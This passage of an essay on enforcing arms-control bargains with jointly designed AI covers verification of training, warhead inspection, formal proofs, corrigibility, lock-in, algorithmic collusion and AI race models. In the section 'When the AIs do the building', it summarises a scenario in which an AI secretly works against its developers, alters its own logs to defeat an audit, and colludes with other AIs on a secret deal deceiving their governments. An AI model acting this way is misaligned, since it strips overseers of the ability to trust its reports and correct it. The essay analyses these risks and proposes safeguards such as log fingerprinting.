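The two countries could do this by each running the full training on its own machines and comparing the final fingerprints. This is Wheeler's test applied to training. It doubles the cost, but governments that would otherwise each train their own model already have the machines. A match would show that neither side had tampered with its run, and neither would have to let inspectors into its data centers. This looks like the most promising substitute for trust.

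Computers round their results, though, and different kinds of chips often round differently, so the two runs would drift apart and their fingerprints wouldn't match. Using identical chips largely avoids this, but a trap built into that type of chip would affect both runs in the same way, and the fingerprints would match despite the trap. To check for such a trap, A and B could repeat a few stretches on a different chip that imitates the first one's rounding exactly, but this would be slow.

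Repeating the training also can't reveal a bad recipe. If B's altered documents got past A's reviewers, both countries would produce the same compromised model and be falsely reassured by the match. Even a recipe nobody has tampered with can produce an AI with aims that nobody chose. Training data doesn't specify what the model should do, as source code does for a compiler.

Every later update raises all of these problems again. AI systems now write much of the code used to build their successors, so Thompson's attack has a close parallel. If the first shared AI helps build the second, it could pass on a hidden aim even if A and B clean up everything they can read. They would be safer keeping the original data and code and rebuilding with other tools than letting the AI revise itself.

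### Measuring a bomb without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a smaller version of this problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling a real warhead, they need to measure it, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The country worries that the device will leak the design secrets, and the inspectors worry that the country has rigged the light.

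The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began developing such a device together in 2007. They agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial electronics (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use, then take the removed module away to examine it.

Britain and Norway tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, with their real roles reversed. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed "Torland", and British inspectors from "Luvania" followed a mock bomb, containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, through several days of dismantling. The device gave the right answer all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had kept track of the bomb.

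However, some of the seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering during the exercise. Most seriously, the device could confirm that a container held the declared material, but not that the object inside had ever been a bomb. The two governments called this the initialization problem and did not solve it.

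In December 2010, Britain and Norway tried again at a British nuclear weapons site, with Norwegian inspectors. According to a UK government presentation (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. This time the hosts were told to put security first and wait for the inspectors to ask. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors had no plans of the building and nobody would tell them how the containers were made, so they couldn't judge whether the seals would work. They left without a workable plan for inspecting the site. Real rivals would probably do worse, since Britain and Norway are close allies.

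The 2015 report also separates trust from confidence. Two states that do not trust each other at all can still be confident that they would notice cheating, and a shared build needs this confidence. To learn which version was easier to check, the two governments wrote the device's software in a language that needs a compiler and again in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions.

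### Who gets the last look?

Designing a device together doesn't solve the problem that each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the host approve several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one at random to use and at least one more to take home and test however they like.

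Suppose there are ten copies and the inspectors take one home. The host's best strategy for cheating is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a good one. If they take three home, its best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that the inspectors' laboratory can recognize a rigged copy and that nobody can swap the chosen device before the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities are not well understood.

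Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make equipment more complicated and harder to check. Their alternative, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), never measures the secret. It uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

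An example with marbles illustrates the principle. B has two closed cups, each holding 60 marbles, and wants to prove that the numbers match without revealing them. B secretly puts 40 marbles in each of two buckets. A tosses a coin to decide which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, so A learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

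If one cup holds only 50 marbles, B can put 50 in the bucket meant for that cup. But half the time A's coin toss will swap the cups, and the buckets will hold 110 and 90. A therefore has a 50% chance of catching B in one round and 97% over five. Glaser (2015) gives the five-round figure as 95%.

In the real method, one cup is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and the other is the warhead under inspection. The marbles are bubbles that neutrons leave in a detector after passing through each warhead. The host loads the detectors beforehand with a negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform image. The method worked in computer simulations. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser still had to find out whether an inspector could tell new bubbles from the preloaded ones, which would reveal the secret. The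 initialization problem also remains, because the method needs a first warhead that everyone knows is real.

### What carries over to a trained model

Random selection also works well for hardware. A could pick some of the shared data center's chips and take them apart in its own laboratory. Random selection doesn't help with copies of the model, because they are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them. Comparing a model with an approved original is easy, because the two sides can compare digital fingerprints.

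Secrecy is less of a problem for a shared AI than it was for warheads. The 2010 exercise failed largely because the hosts couldn't explain their own building, but A and B can give each other full access to a shared AI and a purpose-built data center.

A shared AI would not be as simple as the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues want a device with as few functions as possible, and would forbid either side from including a "black box", meaning any part that the other side doesn't fully understand. By that standard, almost all of a large neural network is a black box. The initialization problem is also worse for an AI, because A and B could guard the finished model perfectly from its first day and still not know what goals it started with.

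### Proving what people can write down

Giving the neural network less to do can reduce the problem. Engineers can write many parts of an enforcer as ordinary code, whose behavior can be formally proved. Someone states in exact logical terms what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms a proof that the program will always do it. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so B's AI could write it and A could run it through its own checker.

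Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said people should stop assuming they will put powerful neural networks directly in charge of things. He wants AI to work like a scientist who finds a better way to fly a rocket to the space station and writes it as code that others can verify, without having to go along to steer. He said his collaborators were already verifying the messaging app Signal.

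Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI is changing that. AI wrote most of the long proof by Duclaux and colleagues, for example. Deciding what to prove may now be the harder part. A commenter on *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* points out that people who test software against a formal description often find they have written the program a second time. The commenter still expects descriptions to be much shorter than programs on average, because it is easier to say what counts as a right answer than how to find one.

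For the training cap, A and B could probably prove that the control program cuts the power whenever the recorded total reaches the limit, and that it accepts only updates with the required signatures. They can't prove that the meters are accurate. They also can't write a formal rule for whether three consecutive runs count as one, because that depends on the treaty's purpose. If a neural network has to answer such questions, A and B could at least limit it to advising, and let proven code and human officials decide what to do.

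### When the AIs do the building

In Dai's proposal, the AIs supervise the construction of their shared successor. They might then understand every part of it, while the governments they work for understand very little.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, rival superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) design a common successor, Consensus-1. It serves the AIs that designed it rather than their principals.

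The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds an audit to the story, in which the US government has two AIs from competing companies test each other. Agent-4 is secretly working against its developers, while Elara-3 is loyal. Each receives the other's full logs, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 can't be trusted. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts down Agent-4 as probably untrustworthy, but by then China has a stolen copy.

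Weeks later, Agent-4, Elara-3 and a Chinese AI design Consensus-1. In public, it enforces an arms control treaty. It also enforces a secret deal, known to only a few American officials, that divides outer space among the three AIs. Many leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, because the AIs deceive them easily and because the main alternative is war. Even its designers aren't certain they gave it the goals they intended.

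These stories are arguments, not evidence. The second story's author was surprised that its ending was so like that of *AI 2027*, but the resemblance proves little because the author took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The author also chose a version in which the deal holds, partly because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, thought its crisis and treaty were a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen when the group plays out such crises as a game. One reader thought a real public would forget a warning about Agent-4 within a day.

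The ambiguous audit is the more useful part, because it depends on details that governments could change. Agent-4 succeeded partly by editing its logs. If its developers had sent a fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside body, Agent-4 could not have rewritten them later without someone noticing. Honest AIs also have a natural advantage in the scenario, because facts eventually contradict a false story, so Elara-3 might have won the argument with more time.

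Governments could also insist on checks that don't depend on the builder's honesty. They could require the AIs to hand over a complete training recipe, with proofs for the ordinary code, and have each country run the training separately. This would stop the AIs from secretly changing the model during training, but they could still design a recipe that looks harmless and produces an AI loyal to them. A superhuman designer might be very good at that.

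A more cautious choice is to give the design work to weaker AIs that people understand better, and to record everything that rival AIs say to each other. In the scenario, the secret deal begins when the AIs contact each other without monitoring. Weaker designers would probably produce a weaker enforcer, which may be good enough to police a training cap but not to keep the peace between superintelligences.

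If only a superintelligence can judge the shared AI's design, a government has to rely on its own AI's assessment. That AI already exists, and Dai thought existing systems were harder to check.

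## Who could change the bargain later, and whom might it harm?

Even if A and B build their shared AI exactly as they agreed, they may later find that the training cap is too high, or that they asked for the wrong thing. Developers want corrigible AIs so that people can fix such mistakes. But the shared AI doesn't bind A if A can correct it without B's consent, and making it impossible for anyone to correct would preserve every mistake in the bargain. Those mistakes may also harm people who had no part in the deal.

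### An AI that one side can switch off

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai also concluded from this conflict that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. Suppose A's AI is corrigible, meaning it must always let A's government shut it down or alter it, and the same rule covers any successor it helps to create. An AI formed by merging with B's would be such a successor, so B would be handing its resources to a system that A can redirect. If merging saves a lot, developers who insist on corrigibility will fall behind.

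Even a small advantage in growth would add up. If the resources of merged AIs grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 8%, the ratio of the merged AIs' resources to everyone else's would rise by about 44% in twenty years.

One reply to Dai's argument is that making a binding promise and delegating work to an AI are separate problems. A's government could bind itself with, for example, chips that block forbidden training runs, then use an AI that obeys it in everything the bargain leaves open. B wouldn't need to trust that AI any more than it trusts A's government, because neither could break the deal. This weakens Dai's argument, but it requires that A not have sole control of the chips. Any arrangement that really binds A includes a part that A can't correct alone, so designers must decide how large that part should be and who can still change it.

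### Leaving room for correction

A and B could agree that only both of them together can change the AI. Suppose each government has a 10% chance in any year of wanting to break the bargain. If A alone controls the AI, the bargain has about a 35% chance of surviving A's changes of mind for ten years. If both must agree to break it, and their wishes are independent, the chance is about 90%. The chance would probably be higher in practice, since a breach that helps B usually hurts A.

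Requiring joint consent also makes repairs harder. If each government independently has a 70% chance of accepting a needed repair in a given year, the chance that both accept is only 49%. Joint consent works best for mistakes that hurt both sides. If a mistake favors B, B can block the repair indefinitely. Similarly, under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people.

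A court could instead hold the power to correct the AI. The court could work much more slowly than the AI, but A and B would have to agree on who appoints the judges.

A narrow mandate is another way to limit the damage. An AI that enforces only the training cap can be fully binding on that subject, while both governments remain free to correct all their other systems. The parties could even do without a sophisticated AI and put money in a simple digital escrow that releases it only after an agreed event. But B can still look for an advantage outside the mandate, such as algorithms that need less computation.

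An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but also how long the bargain protects anyone. In the earlier example of Powell's model, the states fight if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A five-year truce doesn't solve this if A's chance rises by 30 points in that time. B will face the stronger A when the truce ends, so it has a reason to fight before signing.

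What happens by default when a deal reaches its end date matters as much as the date itself. If the deal lapses unless both sides renew it, either side can end it by refusing to renew, as with the expiring rules for chips. If it continues unless both sides end it, the date does little more than prompt a review.

A right to withdraw after notice lets B escape a bad bargain without A's consent. The commitment stays fully in force during the notice period and then ends. Suppose A would need eight months to restart its program, and B could build a decisive lead within three months of leaving. Five months' notice would then be just enough, provided B didn't start building before the notice period ended. A shorter period could let B win by leaving first, while a longer one would keep B for longer in an agreement that might be harming it. A merged AI offers no such exit unless its makers specify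 in advance how to divide it.

### How long could a bargain last?

Governments have never managed to bind their successors for very long. Foreign armies invade, leaders die, people rebel, and new technology changes what societies value. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI able to do all the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as people could remove these sources of change. An institution built on such AI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three parts:

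1. The institution can preserve its aims exactly. It can store whole AI minds that know how to apply those aims to new situations, use digital error correction to keep the files intact, and put copies in many places.
2. It can keep following them. When a hard question comes up, it starts a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values have had no time to drift. It can also brief several copies in different ways and let them vote.
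3. It can prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it begins with uncontested military and economic power, it can watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Voting is very good at removing random errors. If five copies each independently misjudge 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong in less than 1%. But voting can't remove an error that the founders wrote into the bargain, because all the copies share it.

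Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third parts solid and the second less certain. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions that new experiences can shift, and the same may be true of AIs. A very cautious institution could still avoid drift by keeping its AIs away from any line of thought that might change their minds, though this would end progress in moral philosophy. They argue that such stability is feasible, without claiming that anyone will choose it.

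The third part requires most of the world's economic and military powers to set up and arm the institution. An enforcer like the one proposed in "Freeing Thucydides" would come close to meeting this condition. Finnveden and colleagues see reaching agreement as a much larger obstacle than the cost, but they suggest that jointly designed AIs could make agreement easier by solving the commitment problem. The same technology could therefore help rivals reach a bargain and make it very hard to undo.

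This is dangerous if the negotiators are in a hurry and haven't worked out what they value. The American states made such a bargain in 1787. Their Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. The people who suffered most had no part in the deal. Congress banned the trade as soon as the term ended, but a perfect enforcer with no expiry date would still be protecting it.

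However, a bargain can give people time to think. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a group unsure of its values could fix only the conditions for deciding well. It could protect its institutions against all but a few kinds of change that it endorses, such as those that come from democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also begin with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and extend it as its members became more confident. Without such an arrangement, people may not get the chance to reflect, because AIs that think much faster than people could cause many years' worth of upheaval in a single year.

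People disagree about how much that time is worth. Under a proposal called AI 2040, countries would pause AI at a high level of capability and use the pause for research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) before continuing. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, doubts that such a period would achieve much. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix many small problems without a grand theory of why planes crash. Decker may be right about the engineering, but negotiators could also use a pause to reconsider the terms of the bargain. The main difficulty is that whoever benefits from the temporary terms will resist changing them, so the parties should settle who can reopen them before the pause begins.

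### People with no seat at the table

When economists call a bargain Pareto-optimal, they usually compare only what the parties get. A merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities gives country C a weight of zero. It would build a dam that raised A's utility by 1 even if the flooding lowered C's by 100, unless A or B cared about C.

The parties' own citizens may be in the same position, because governments do the negotiating. Two unpopular rulers could instruct an enforcer to protect each of them from revolt as well as invasion. Their citizens would then lose one of the few ways to get rid of a bad government.

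Strong states have often made peace with each other at the expense of weaker ones. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. AIs could likewise make agreements with each other at people's expense, as the AIs that design Consensus-1 do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Giving C a veto would protect it better but make the bargain harder to correct. If each government independently accepts a needed repair 70% of the time, adding a third government lowers the chance that all of them agree from 49% to 34%.

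### When pricing algorithms cooperate

Economists have studied this kind of harm closely in markets, because many firms now let software set their prices. Suppose A and B sell the same product, which costs $4 to make. Ten customers each value it differently, at $5, $6 and so on up to $14. Each firm can charge $6 or $10. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same. The table shows A's profit.

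| A's profit | B charges $6 | B charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $6 | $9 | $18 |
| A charges $10 | $0 | $15 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so if the firms choose only once, both charge $6. If they could agree to charge $10, they would gain a total of $12. Their customers would lose $26, partly because four of them would stop buying.

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) considered firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a time. Each firm's algorithm can become known to its rival, and both firms can later revise theirs. Salcedo showed that, under certain conditions, the firms' joint profits always end up close to those of a monopoly.

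*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) gives a simple explanation of why low prices don't last. In the model, each algorithm reacts to the other firm's price almost at once, but a firm can only occasionally replace its algorithm.

1. Suppose A's algorithm always charges $6. If B's does too, each firm earns $9.
2. B can instead install an algorithm that copies A's price. B still charges $6 for now, so this costs it nothing.
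3. When A next revises its algorithm, its best choice is to copy B's price as well, starting from $10. Both firms then charge $10 and earn $15 each. Neither gains by cutting its price, because the other would match the cut almost immediately.

Lamba and Zhuk found that the firms always end up at the monopoly price when there are only two possible prices and demand follows either of two standard models. With more prices to choose from, both firms still earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns about half the monopoly profit or more.

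These results assume that each firm responds only to its rival's current algorithm. If firms can respond to the whole history of past algorithms, many other outcomes are possible, including competition. However, in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) consider the strategies needed to sustain competition too complicated to be realistic.

They also note that Salcedo's main result covers only firms that almost never revise their algorithms. Their own result holds even when firms revise them five or ten times a year. This is encouraging for treaties with expiry dates, since it means commitments lasting a few weeks can support cooperation. But a firm loses very little before its algorithm responds to a rival's price cut. A state can't rely on such short commitments if its rival could win the race in the weeks after one expires.

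*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Algorithms may not need to see each other's rules to collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated pairs of learning algorithms that observed only market prices and their own profits. In 36% of the simulations, they learned to punish price cuts so effectively that neither could profit from a brief one.

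Other work suggests that collusion depends on how people set up the software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) found that prices stayed close to competitive levels when designers each tuned an algorithm only for their own benefit, and rose when the designers coordinated. This is less reassuring for jointly built AIs, because their designers have to coordinate.

A shared adviser can also harm outsiders more as it becomes more accurate. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an algorithm that knows more than the competing firms about demand or costs, and tells them only what will maximize their joint profit. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that making this algorithm more accurate hurts consumers whenever more accurate information would hurt them under a monopoly.

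This is hard to address legally because firms can generally match each other's prices as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains that similar prices are ambiguous evidence, since competing firms may be responding to the same market conditions. Any ban would also deter some efficient behavior. Sethi argues that these reasons for tolerance don't apply to algorithms. A regulator can at least read an algorithm's code, but can't read an executive's intentions.

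It is still hard to say which code to forbid, as the computer scientist Aaron Roth acknowledges in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). US officials and legislators have proposed banning pricing algorithms or communication between them. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that sweeping bans could also rule out algorithms that find competitive prices. A general ban on agreements between AIs would likewise stop arms control agreements as well as price fixing.

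### Would AIs keep a law that protects people?

Outsiders would be safer if the parties to a bargain depended on the same rules that protect everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson relies on this idea in *Prefer Law To Values*, which compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbors who respect their property, whatever else those neighbors value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

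In a later essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that the law treat people and robots as similarly as possible. He also wants the two groups to live among each other, so that many alliances include members of both.

The argument depends on what AIs would lose by breaking the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the obvious calculation, in which powerful AIs take people's property if its value, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of what people would produce with it. Suppose the property is worth 100 to the AIs, taking it costs 20, and people would produce 10 with it. The AIs would gain 80 by taking it, which is more than 10, so they take it. Now suppose the AIs also rely on the law in their dealings with each other, this is worth 500 to them, and robbing people would reduce that value by a fifth, or 100. Taking the property then costs 120,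 which is more than it is worth, so they leave it alone.

Dai replied to Hanson that AIs able to merge their objectives would no longer need law to keep the peace among themselves. That would remove the extra cost, so robbing people would cost 20 again. Dai therefore thought that efforts to preserve today's legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. Dai also thought that even a comfortable retirement for humanity would most likely waste nearly all of the good that the universe's resources could do.

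The reply depends on AIs merging, and nobody yet knows how to merge two AIs with different designs. AIs that stay separate will need some rules, but they could write new ones that cover only themselves, much as the powers in Berlin cooperated over Africa without giving Africans the same protection. Hanson's advice to mix people and AIs is useful here because if they own companies together and depend on the same contracts, AIs will find it harder to write rules that let them rob people without putting some of their own property at risk.

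## Would rivals reach such a bargain before one of them wins?

All the designs for enforcing a bargain take time to build, and a race for advanced AI may end before any of them is ready. Once one side has won, it has little reason to bargain. Fast progress makes a deal harder to reach, even though it also makes one more valuable.

### What fast progress does to a deal

Fast progress in AI could bring the sudden shifts in power that lead to war in Powell's model. A shift that takes twenty years leaves time for many concessions. If A is one year away from AI that would let it dominate B, A can't concede much before then, so B may decide to sabotage A's data centers while it still can.

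Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers can keep the United States and China cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two such proposals. The threat might restrain A, but B would have to judge from intelligence reports how close A was to winning, and could easily attack too late or for no reason.

However, AI powerful enough to decide the race might also be dangerous to whoever builds it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a player gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 if both cooperate. Suppose defecting means building a superintelligence, and with probability c this causes a disaster that leaves the builder with 0. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 3(1 − c), which is less than 2 if c is above one third. In that case, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.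 *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma and concludes that states could avoid the race by verifying each other's restraint.

Both governments would have to believe in the danger, though. If B puts c at 10%, defecting is worth 2.7 to B, and B will race whatever A does. A bigger prize doesn't necessarily make rivals more careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, once the market exceeds a certain size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

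*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make it easier to verify. That looks doubtful today, because frontier companies sell their models to the public and can use the same chips to serve customers and do research.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

Even rivals who agree about the danger may fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each improve their technology at a steady pace until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could wipe out both. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

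If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, the danger grows large enough that a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to advance no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

Monitoring is slower in reality, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and future profits lose value at 10%. Disaster happens after an average of one year of racing. The model has no fixed unit of time, so the years are illustrative. The table shows what a firm can expect, in multiples of its current yearly profit, if the delay averages one month.

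| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops when it finds out | 9.6 |
| The firm stops, and the rival stops when it finds out | 9.1 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Both firms would like to stop together. If they can't, each wants to stop second, because the firm that stops first falls behind until the other notices. Each may therefore wait for the other while the danger continues. Fast monitoring keeps this wait short, and Fudenberg and Koh proved that, under certain conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the monitoring delay. If monitoring is very slow, both firms may race until disaster because each expects the other to keep racing. In this example, that would require an average delay of more than 15 years, because disaster is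 so likely. If disaster took 20 months on average, a delay of seven years would be enough.

Distrust has a stranger effect. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With the same numbers, the outcome depends on the average delay:

- If it is longer than about 2.3 years, two willing firms can stop together at the start, although they may also race forever.
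- If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster.
- If it is shorter than about seven months, racing forever is no longer self-sustaining, because a firm would gain by stopping first.

Moderately fast monitoring is the worst of these. A firm loses little enough by waiting for proof that it is tempted to wait, but its rival would respond too slowly to make going first worthwhile. More trust helps a lot. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing, and the delay averages a month, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 0.3%.

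Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in the newsletter *Import AI 468* that a slowdown needs both openness about companies' progress and tools to check what they report. The model also suggests that the hardware described earlier could be used to lock both sides' chips at the same moment, so that neither side would have to stop first.

### Slowing down without stopping

Stopping permanently is a lot to ask of rivals, but the firms modelled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. The firms can agree to keep their technology level with safety research, with each ready to race if it discovers that the other has gone faster.

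Hidden models make this harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 35%, that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and that firms discount future profits at 10%. If getting ahead of safety research carries a 5% yearly risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can last only if hidden progress is discovered within about 21 months. At a 3% risk, the limit is four and a half months. Below 2.5%, no monitoring is fast enough, because each firm would rather race anyway.

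Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay. This can be done with existing technology if the companies are willing to let the evaluator in and let it report its findings to their rivals.

### Would the enforcer come too late?

An AI able to enforce a bargain between great powers might have to be so capable that building it would finish the race it was supposed to stop. The rivals would then have to make a deal before they had an AI to enforce it.

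Rivals could start with a cruder deal that relies on people and hardware, such as inspectors who count chips. That could give them time to develop stronger verification, and eventually an AI that both sides trust. The main danger is that the early deal would have to survive without the enforcement that would make it reliable.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries, including China, pursue their own interests and cheat when it pays. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the contributors, describes a deal that is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can:

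1. The two countries take joint control of new AI chips. Auditors from both sides would check that factories ship only to licensed customers.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors install devices that monitor what the other is doing.

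Companies would keep developing AI in these data centers, under a limit on its abilities that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend up to a decade on alignment. Governments would let AI control things like nuclear weapons only around 2040, once they were very sure that their AIs shared the aims people had given them. AI would therefore enforce the agreement only at the end of the plan, after people had kept the peace for more than ten years.

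The essay argues that China would have good reasons to accept, because it shares many of the same fears and, if it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie. The monitoring also looks inexpensive. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

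The missing 1.5% of chips is a bigger worry. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Smaller violations could come sooner. If a country with two million chips hid 1.5% of them, it would have 30,000 for secret training. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip assumed earlier, it could break the training cap of 10²⁷ operations in about two years and eight months. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, then three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in four months.

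The deal could also collapse. *Introducing Plan A* mentions the nuclear arms treaty New START, which Russia and the United States allowed to expire in 2026. By the time an AI deal collapsed, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and a new race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to destroy any data centers built during the deal if the deal breaks down. This would reduce the sudden shift in power that makes collapse so dangerous. But each side would most want to keep its machines when the deal collapsed, so the means of destroying them would have to be outside the owner's control.

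### Objections to slowing down

A common objection to any moratorium is that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued of a pause in 2025 (quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*). This objection is strong against a pause by one country, but Plan A would hold China to the same limits. A critic of Plan A would have to show that the verification would fail, or that the United States should prefer an open race that it might lose.

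Others object to the delay itself. *Introducing Plan A* anticipates this objection from accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, and answers that even its slower path would bring far more growth than they predict. Decker's doubt that a pause would do much for alignment is harder to answer. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be enough if expert-level AIs did most of the research honestly, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

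Timing may be the most serious problem. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the monitoring technology was one to two years away. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. If both estimates are right, the monitoring technology might not be ready before AI begins to speed up its own development.

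Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American progress, so this would slow both countries. But it would require the United States to move first, which, judging by the racing model, is unattractive unless the leader expects a quick response.

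### What governments have agreed

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments planned the next exchange for November, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, soon warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Joint control of the chip supply would be hard to reconcile with that position.

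Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help prepare for verification by showing each side how the other tests its models, but it wouldn't let either side inspect the other's models.

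The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen and agreed to establish basic safety guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, or whether anyone raised verification.

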